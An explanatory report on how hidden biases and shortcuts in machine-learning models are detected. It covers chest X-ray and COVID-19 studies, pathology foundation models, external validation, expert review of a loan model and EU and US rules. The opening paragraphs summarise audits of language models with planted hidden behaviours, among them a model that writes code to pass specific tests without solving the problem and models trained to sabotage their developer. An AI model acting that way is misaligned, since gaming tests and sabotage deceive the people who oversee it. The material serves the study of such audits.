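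Tools that read the model's activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though with one model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. Another model's hidden behaviour was to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never connected the features to the behaviour. As with the heatmaps of Cardozo and colleagues, the inspector had the evidence but didn't know how to interpret it.

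Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strongly not to confess it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

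An inspector who expects to find something may find it where it doesn't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to name a model's hidden behaviour or say that there was none, and was told to commit to an answer "even if the evidence is weak". Such instructions may lead to more false alarms, but a test can reveal these only if some of the models have no hidden behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

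A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour both in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

These audits show that inspectors can find a flaw nobody has described to them, especially when they can question the model freely and follow up on what they notice. However, the audits did not test for sample bias. The researchers added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. The auditors also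 know they are looking for a flaw, and any attentive person would find most of the behaviours odd.

A bias learned from medical data may be hard to notice because the model's output can look like an ordinary diagnosis. If a language model keeps praising Russia's foreign policy, anyone who asks about the subject can notice, but the fracture network gave correct diagnoses while relying on the scanner. A comparable test would give doctors several diagnostic models, only some of them trained on flawed data, without telling them which models were flawed or how. The study of 200 people comes closest to this, but it used dog breeds instead of medical diagnoses.

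## Would a test on data from elsewhere find the same biases?

Because people often miss planted artefacts, a developer might test the model at another hospital instead of inspecting it. The argument is that a model that still works there can't depend on the first hospital's tags. External validation is useful because nobody has to guess the shortcut beforehand and the result is a number that users care about.

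Some researchers have argued that a developer can estimate a model's accuracy on data from elsewhere even without labelling that data. In many benchmarks, the models that score best on familiar data also score best on outside data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a procedure based on this pattern. The developer takes many pairs of models and records how often each pair gives the same answer, first on familiar data and then on unlabelled outside data. If the two rates, plotted against each other, fall on a straight line (after a standard rescaling), the models' accuracies should fall on roughly the same line. The developer can then pick the model with the best internal score and use the line to estimate its accuracy elsewhere.

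This can fail if the models share a shortcut. Two models that use only the hospital tag will make the same prediction for every patient, even as their accuracy falls from 90% in the dataset to 50% in use.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested the idea in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUC of three networks on new images.

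| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In the pooled test, about three quarters of the patient pairs that AUC compares contain an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and its AUC was 0.861.

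A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but it did not need them. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough alone to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

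The researchers tested whether differing disease rates cause networks to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
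| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in rates grew, the network scored higher on the internal test and lower in Indiana. A developer choosing by internal score would have picked the one of the five that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure there is uncertain by about ±0.09, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more cases.

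The external test worked well here, but its result depended on which hospital supplied the data. The networks trained on a single hospital did significantly worse at the other one, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana, so a team at Mount Sinai that tested only in Indiana might have approved its network. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show what caused it. Mount Sinai's labels counted as positive any report in which the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used, so part of the fall between hospitals may come from the labels rather than a shortcut.

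A hospital that builds a model for its own use still faces this problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

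External tests can also expose plain mistakes. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. When they mixed all the scanners in training and testing, one of their models detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUC of 0.726. When they kept that scanner out of the training data, the AUC was 0.171, far worse than guessing. They traced the gap to a software error that left the cropped liver image empty in 115 examinations.

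### COVID-19 from X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so research teams often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way to see what networks would learn from it.

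Their Dataset I combined 408 positive images, taken from an online collection of images from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Dataset II was supposed to be better because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and a single research team had published both collections. However, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the collections covered different periods.

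Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half their performance on Dataset II, apparently measured as AUC above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on Dataset I, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. A small network and a logistic regression, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, showed the same gap. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since images in scientific papers tend to show obvious cases while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

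They then used heatmaps to see what the networks relied on. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with many reference images x′, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The score of pixel i is:

φᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

As α goes from 0 to 1, the reference image gradually turns into x, and the method averages the pixel's gradient along the way. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

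A heatmap can highlight an artefact that the network does not use, as the planted-artefact experiments showed, so the researchers made two further checks. First, they trained a pair of generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Converting an image and then back had to roughly reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. To make an image look positive, the generative network clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. But the generative networks also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The diagnostic networks reliably assigned the converted images to the opposite class, so the conversion must have changed most of what those networks used. This result does not show how much of that was lung and how much was marker.

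The second check distinguished between the two. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image by hand, without changing the lungs. This raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's log-odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's by as much. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

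According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, a model of the kind studied, though it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients.

### Shortcuts that work everywhere

In the COVID-19 study, the external test revealed a problem, and inspection identified the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts also worked on the outside data. Patients' positions differed in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that relied on this difference would keep some of its accuracy on outside data without using information from the lungs. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on images from the original source. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it can also raise the external score.

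They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, since half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts may explain part of the rest. The hand-edited images support the idea that positioning was one of these shortcuts. The evidence that sex was another is weaker, because it comes from networks trained to recognise sex and not from the COVID-19 networks. Nobody measured how much either contributed to performance on the outside data.

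Zech and colleagues describe a bias that tests might miss at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, and it would stay accurate at other hospitals because doctors there use tubes too. But it would fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet had the tube inserted.

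External validation can also miss surrogates in tabular data, such as asthma standing in for intensive care or cost for need. It can detect patterns that vary from place to place, but many important ones come from medical practice or social conditions that are much the same everywhere.

### What an average can hide

A model can also score well on external data and still do badly for a large group of patients. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients. Model A is right for 600 of the first 750 patients and 150 of the other 250. Model B is right for 585 of the first group and 225 of the second. Model B has the higher overall accuracy, 81% compared with 75%, but it is less accurate for the first group, which is three quarters of the patients.

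Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real data. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell images with an abnormality from images without one, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, which is accuracy on the line. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a set s of external images of a given size for which the correlation was as low as possible:

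minimise corr(internal accuracy, accuracy on the images in s), with the size of s fixed

It found 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60. On these images, the models with better internal scores tended to do worse.

A search like this could succeed by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result also held when the two groups had entirely different network designs. The correlation stayed positive in random sets of images and was near zero in the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult cases alone do not explain the negative correlation. The hidden group made up about 40% of tissue images from one hospital and half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of a benchmark of photographs and drawings.

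Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for up to 75% of new data. That claim is stronger than the correlation of −0.60, which describes a tendency across many models and doesn't mean that the top model must come last. But the correlation does undermine the advice to pick the model with the best internal score. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, had already found inverse patterns and warned that anyone who selects models this way will miss the best ones.

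Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to look for hidden groups, and finding a group doesn't explain what sets it apart. In the chest X-rays, the selected images differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed certain conditions of the lung lining. Most datasets don't record such details.

Testing known subgroups takes fewer resources, but scores on small subgroups are unreliable. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, they were consistently too high. If a subgroup has only two cases, a team that tries many settings may find a model that gets both right by luck.

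### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many developers of medical software now start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, usually without labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developers fit a small classifier to these embeddings. If the embeddings contain a hospital signature, every classifier built on them can use that signature as a shortcut.

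de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in different ways, which has nothing to do with the patient's disease. For each of 2,000 images, they found the 50 images with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

R = number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same medical centre

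An R below 1 means that an image's neighbours are more likely to share its medical centre than its cancer type. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. A simple classifier using embeddings from the Phikon-v2 model identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

They also traced how the signature led to errors, using a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its neighbours. When this classifier confused breast and colon cancer, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, about 20% should have come from the image's own centre if the centre made no difference. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours did.

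A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the study's own version of the index, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and none was fully robust. Further training raised the scores of every model tested in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), in many cases to around 0.9.

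Radiology models also encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using chest X-ray embeddings could pick the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 with 85.7% accuracy and the institution out of 37 with 46.6% accuracy.

A signature is not always harmful. Pritha and colleagues could identify the scanner from every liver representation they tested, but the strength of the signature did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* reports encouraging results for several foundation models on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. A signature is therefore a reason to test the finished classifier on images from other hospitals, but it is not enough by itself to reject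 the classifier.

### Checking the data before training

The signature can be in the scans before a model learns anything. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tried to predict where brain scans had been taken, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The embeddings of a model trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948. The same network, untrained and with random weights, scored 0.956. The scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points and used without any network, scored 0.95. Adjusting the embeddings for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result.

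A shortcut can therefore be anticipated before training, by checking whether the images reveal which hospital they came from and whether disease rates differ between hospitals. To check the images, DeGrave and colleagues averaged all those in each collection. The markers and borders differed so consistently between collections that they were visible in the averages. Zech and colleagues' trivial model measures the difference in disease rates and needs only a list of patients with their hospitals and diagnoses.

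*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more systematic audit. Each "detective" is a network trained to recognise one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast, from X-rays of healthy people, so it cannot have learned signs of the disease. The auditor then tests how well its output separates the positive from the negative images in a COVID-19 dataset. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 means that the property differs between the two classes, so a model could use it as a shortcut. The audit found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

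One of those three was the Valencia collection, which DeGrave and colleagues used for the positive images in Dataset II. They combined it with negative images from another collection, and their networks still learned shortcuts. An audit therefore has to cover the dataset exactly as the developer will use it. It is also limited to the properties someone has thought to check, so a test for differences in sharpness will not detect differences in the shoulders. General quality-control software, such as that described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, helps by selecting a small set of images for people to examine.

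### Which test misses what

An audit can show that a shortcut is available, but finding out whether a model uses it requires testing or inspecting the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for inspecting models but accepts that current methods still have trouble detecting spurious correlations. The table compares the five kinds of test.

| Test | Biases it misses | Why |
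|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Any pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as a hospital tag or a difference in disease rates | The test cases come from the same source and contain the same pattern |
| External test | Shortcuts that also work elsewhere, such as patient position or chest tubes; surrogate targets, such as cost for need; failures in part of the new population | The outside data share the pattern or the faulty label, or the average hides the failure |
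| Subgroup test | Failures in groups that nobody recorded or thought of, and in very small groups | The tester has to know each patient's group, and a few cases give an unreliable score |
| Dataset audit | Artefacts for which nobody has written a check; surrogate targets | The auditor checks a list of known properties and usually takes the labels as given |
| Inspection | Signals spread across the whole image, such as blur or the scanner behind the hip-fracture predictions; surrogates that look medically sensible; surrogate targets, if the inspector reads only the inputs | A person has to recognise the pattern as wrong, and some patterns are invisible or plausible |

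## How is a model checked against expert knowledge before release?

Inspection depends on somebody recognising that a pattern is wrong, but people are good at thinking of reasons why a pattern might be right. To guard against this, a review can have experts write down their expectations before they see the model: which way each input should push the prediction, the rough shape of that effect, and which inputs should make no difference. Someone then compares the model with these expectations and lists every mismatch. A mismatch can come from a fault in the data, a surrogate variable, noise, or a real discovery that is new to the experts. These causes would have different effects, so the team can choose a follow-up test to tell them apart.

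### A loan model with one surprise

Suppose a bank has fitted an additive model to 20,000 past loans to predict which borrowers will default. Two loan officers fill in the middle column of this table before anyone plots the model's curves.

| Input | What the officers expect | What the model's curve does |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Risk falls, then levels off | Falls up to about $70,000, then stays flat |
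| Debt-to-income ratio | Risk rises | Rises |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Risk rises with each one | Rises up to two, then drops at three or more |
| Years in current job | Risk falls, then levels off | Falls for five years, then stays flat |
| Day of the week of the application | No effect | Stays within 0.02 of zero |

The officers can leave a row blank if they have no firm view, because guesses only create false mismatches. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, similarly applies expert knowledge to an input's curve only if engineers understand the physics of that input.

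Only missed payments show a surprising pattern. Of the 1,000 borrowers with two missed payments, 120 (12%) defaulted, compared with only 16 (4%) of the 400 with three or more. We assume the two groups are alike in the other four inputs.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the bank finds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The gap is small enough to be chance | 16 defaults, where a rate of 12% would give 48 |
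| Data fault | The files contain wrong entries | 50 files all match the credit bureau's reports |
| Surrogate | The low risk disappears once something unrecorded is taken into account | 10 of 360 defaulted with a guarantor, 6 of 40 without |
| Real discovery | The low risk remains whatever else the bank checks | It does not remain |

The data fault was worth checking because credit files often use special codes. If 9 meant "no record", the model would treat it as nine missed payments. But such an error would have to affect most of the 400 files to explain the drop, so checking 50 of them is enough.

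The officers found the guarantors when they read the files. The bank required a guarantor for anyone with three or more missed payments, but the model didn't have this as an input, so a high number of missed payments was a surrogate for having a guarantor. The 40 people with three or more missed payments and no guarantor defaulted at a rate of 15%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%, so the bank still can't say that three missed payments are worse than two. The 15% may also be too low for ordinary applicants, because a manager approved those 40 as exceptions and presumably chose people who seemed reliable.

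The model predicts defaults correctly as long as the bank keeps its rule, and the drop in predicted risk would improve its score on a held-out test. If the bank used the model for online loans without guarantors, the model would assign people with three missed payments a third of the risk it assigns people with two.

### Checks that software can run

Some expectations are precise enough for software to test. The officers' view that risk never falls as missed payments rise is a monotonicity condition:

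f(v′, other inputs) ≥ f(v, other inputs) whenever v′ > v

In an additive model without pair terms, the condition holds if the input's own curve never falls. If the input also belongs to a pair, the software has to add the pair's contribution to that curve and check the sum for every value of the other input. For example, going from one missed payment to two might add 0.4 on the main curve, while a pair term with income subtracts 0.6 for poor applicants, so their predicted risk falls by 0.2 even though the main curve rises. With an opaque model, the software can only raise the input in many real applications and look for predictions that fall.

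Developers can also force the condition on the model during training. A more useful check is to fit the model with and without the condition and compare the errors on held-out loans. If the errors are about the same, the drop was probably noise. If the constrained model does worse, the drop is really in the data, though the reason for it may not last.

The bank's constrained model would do worse because it could no longer predict how rarely loans with guarantors default. Based on missed payments alone, the best-fitting curve that never falls gives everyone with two or more missed payments the same risk, 9.7% (136 in 1,400), which is too low for people with two. The constraint also removes the drop in the plot that led the officers to the guarantors, so a team that imposes constraints from the start may never learn what was wrong with its data.

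A causal diagram sets out the experts' beliefs about what affects what. For missed payments, the officers would draw two paths:

- missed payments → default
- missed payments → guarantor → default

The first path raises the risk and the second lowers it. The model, which has no input for guarantors, learns the combined result:

default rate = 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 15% = 4%

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of these borrowers with and without a guarantor. The bank's lending rule determines those shares, so the weights will change if the rule does. Someone who had drawn the diagram before seeing the curve could have predicted the drop.

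Data can also show that a diagram is wrong. The officers would draw no arrow to or from the day of the week, so the day should be unrelated to default. If it were related, the diagram would be missing an arrow, perhaps because one careless broker sends in all his applications on Fridays. But passing such a test doesn't prove that a diagram is correct.

For irrelevant inputs, the software changes only that input and checks that the prediction hardly moves:

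|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ τ

Here x′ is the altered case and τ is a tolerance the team sets beforehand. Examples of this test include swapping the hospital tag on an X-ray and changing the name on a job application. In the loan model, changing the day moves the log-odds by at most 0.04, which changes the odds by at most about 4%. That could still flip the decision for an applicant right at the cutoff. The test also detects only direct use of the input, so a model that doesn't use an applicant's ethnicity passes even if it relies heavily on the postal code.

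### Explaining a pattern away

The best evidence that reviewers should commit themselves early comes from a study of people who did not. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company models that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants saw the curves of an additive model, and five saw SHAP plots of a different model. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked a question about each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying that more testing was needed.

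| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The false ages made predicted income spike at 38, much like the dip at the average P/F ratio in the intensive-care data. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate check on the same faulty data, got the same answer and concluded that nothing was wrong. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

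Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw manipulated plots, with the names of the inputs rearranged so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the genuine plots, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for release. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. One participant asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, who had seen the genuine plots, explained that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit.

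People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the plots were manipulated. These results favour readable models, though people can read a curve correctly without objecting to it. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which people misused or over-trusted explanation tools, and the 200 people who rated dog-breed classifiers had similar trouble.

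The participants in the 2020 study were data experts rather than experts on incomes, and none of them wrote down their expectations first. The study shows what goes wrong without that step, but not how much the step would help. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* comes closer to testing it. Its researchers extracted 126 rules from intensive-care data, each describing a group of patients, and asked 15 clinicians to judge how risky each group was compared with all patients. The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. The researchers studied the rules with the largest disagreements and found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder. The clinicians gave their own estimates and the researchers made the comparison, so the clinicians had no risk curve to rationalise.

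### When the expert is wrong

Experts are sometimes mistaken, and a review that treats their views as the standard would discard what the model has learned in the cases where the experts are wrong. For example, the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients, found a U-shaped relation between blood pressure after a stroke and the risk of a bad outcome. Patients with low pressure did badly, as did those with high pressure. A reviewer who knows that high blood pressure causes strokes might expect the risk to rise steadily with pressure, but "correcting" the low end of the curve to match would make the model worse.

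Because the experts can be wrong, a mismatch between the model and their list leads to a test, not an automatic correction of the model. If the test supports the model, the experts change their list. They should keep the original version so that others can see which expectations they revised and why.

Most relationships that look new in a flexible model are probably noise. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested 601 unexpected relationships that a language model had found in eight models trained on the stroke trial's earlier patients. Among patients who joined the trial later, 11% of these relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs and all 17 of the established relationships tested. Some of the unexpected relationships that failed may be real effects too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients.

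A relationship that holds up in later data may still be a surrogate for a hidden cause. For example, if guarantors keep the default rate low among borrowers who have missed three payments, the same low rate would appear in next year's loans because the guarantors would still be there. New data from the same source can rule out noise, but telling a surrogate from a discovery requires a test that changes or measures the suspected hidden cause.

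Experts can miss a wrong pattern when it matches their expectations. If loan officers have long charged people from a certain district higher interest because they believed them to be bad borrowers, more of those people may default as a result. The model will then learn that the district is risky, which won't surprise the officers. It therefore helps if someone who did not make the past decisions also reviews the model.

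### Language models as readers

Reading dozens of curves is tedious, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) turned each curve of a pneumonia model into text listing its ranges and heights. They showed the curves to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time and asked it to point out anything abnormal. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but each curve took up at most a tenth of the available space.

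In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 read 31 curves from several datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves, while GPT-3.5 read 3 values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 curves. GPT-4 also recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves (those that only rise or only fall), but it misclassified 9 of 50 other curves as monotone, mostly ones that were close to it. Ordinary software can check monotonicity exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for that check.

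A language model might also ignore the curve and repeat what it learned in training. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 reported that men were more likely to survive, which matched the altered model, and added that this was counterintuitive.

In the pneumonia model, GPT-4 identified a drop in risk at high creatinine levels and gave sparse data or more aggressive treatment as possible reasons. A clinician rated this answer accurate and potentially useful. GPT-4 also flagged that some albumin levels were negative, which is impossible. But its ranked list of surprises left out asthma, the pattern that doctors had objected to in the 1990s. The list did include the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, which is expected in seriously ill patients because very low pressure is a danger sign. GPT-4 attributed the patterns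 as a group to overfitting, confounding, data quality or peculiarities of the dataset, so reviewers would still have to work out which explanation applied to each pattern.

A language model's arithmetic needs checking even when its explanation is fluent. Lengerich and colleagues call one of GPT-4's answers correct when it is wrong. They asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, and GPT-4 converted the height of the age curve, 0.29, directly into a probability of 57.2%, leaving out the baseline. Adding the baseline of −2.20 from the 2015 pneumonia model gives log-odds of −1.91 and a probability of about 13%.

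When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for surprising findings without giving it a model to examine, it invented five, including a lower death rate among smokers, and gave a reason for each. GPT-4, given the same request, replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

Newer models can do much more. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra only a tool for querying the model under review, without any curves. It wrote formulas for 32 models that explained, on average, 97.6% of the variation in the models' predicted log-odds, although a typical formula had 128 terms. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it named the three kinds of problem to report, so the result may not hold for other kinds of flaw.

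The drawback is the number of other problems reported. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small features of the models, typically steps of about 0.15 in the log-odds, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. The order of its list did not help, since the top item passed the test in only 6 of those runs. Software can check many of the claims by querying the inspected model before a person sees them.

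The querying tool matters too. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could work out what clinical neural networks did from their weights alone. Without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but found a planted interaction between inputs in only one of three runs on networks with 3,457 weights. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) instead designs predictive models to be easy for AI agents to interpret. Coding agents proposed new types of model for tabular data and scored them on how well they predicted and how easily other agents could interpret them.

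### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties on biased data. Article 10, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page as amended in July 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and representative datasets, examine them for possible biases, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The last duty applies to surrogate targets, since the developers of the health-care software would have had to write down that they were using cost to stand for need. But Article 10 concerns the datasets, so a developer could follow it without plotting any of the model's curves.

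The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use, so the bank's model would be covered if it operated in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published.

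The same regulation added Article 4a, which, as an exception, lets developers process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Without such data, a lender can't test whether part of its score is a proxy for ethnicity.

US bank supervisors call this kind of review an evaluation of a model's "conceptual soundness". Their 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks to judge the quality of a model's design and the evidence for the variables it uses. On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance takes a risk-based approach and, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use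 of Risk Management Models*, sets no enforceable standards. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which is listed among the rescinded documents in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls novel and rapidly evolving. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it still applies to other AI models. The loan model is therefore covered, but a language model that the bank used to read the curves would not be.

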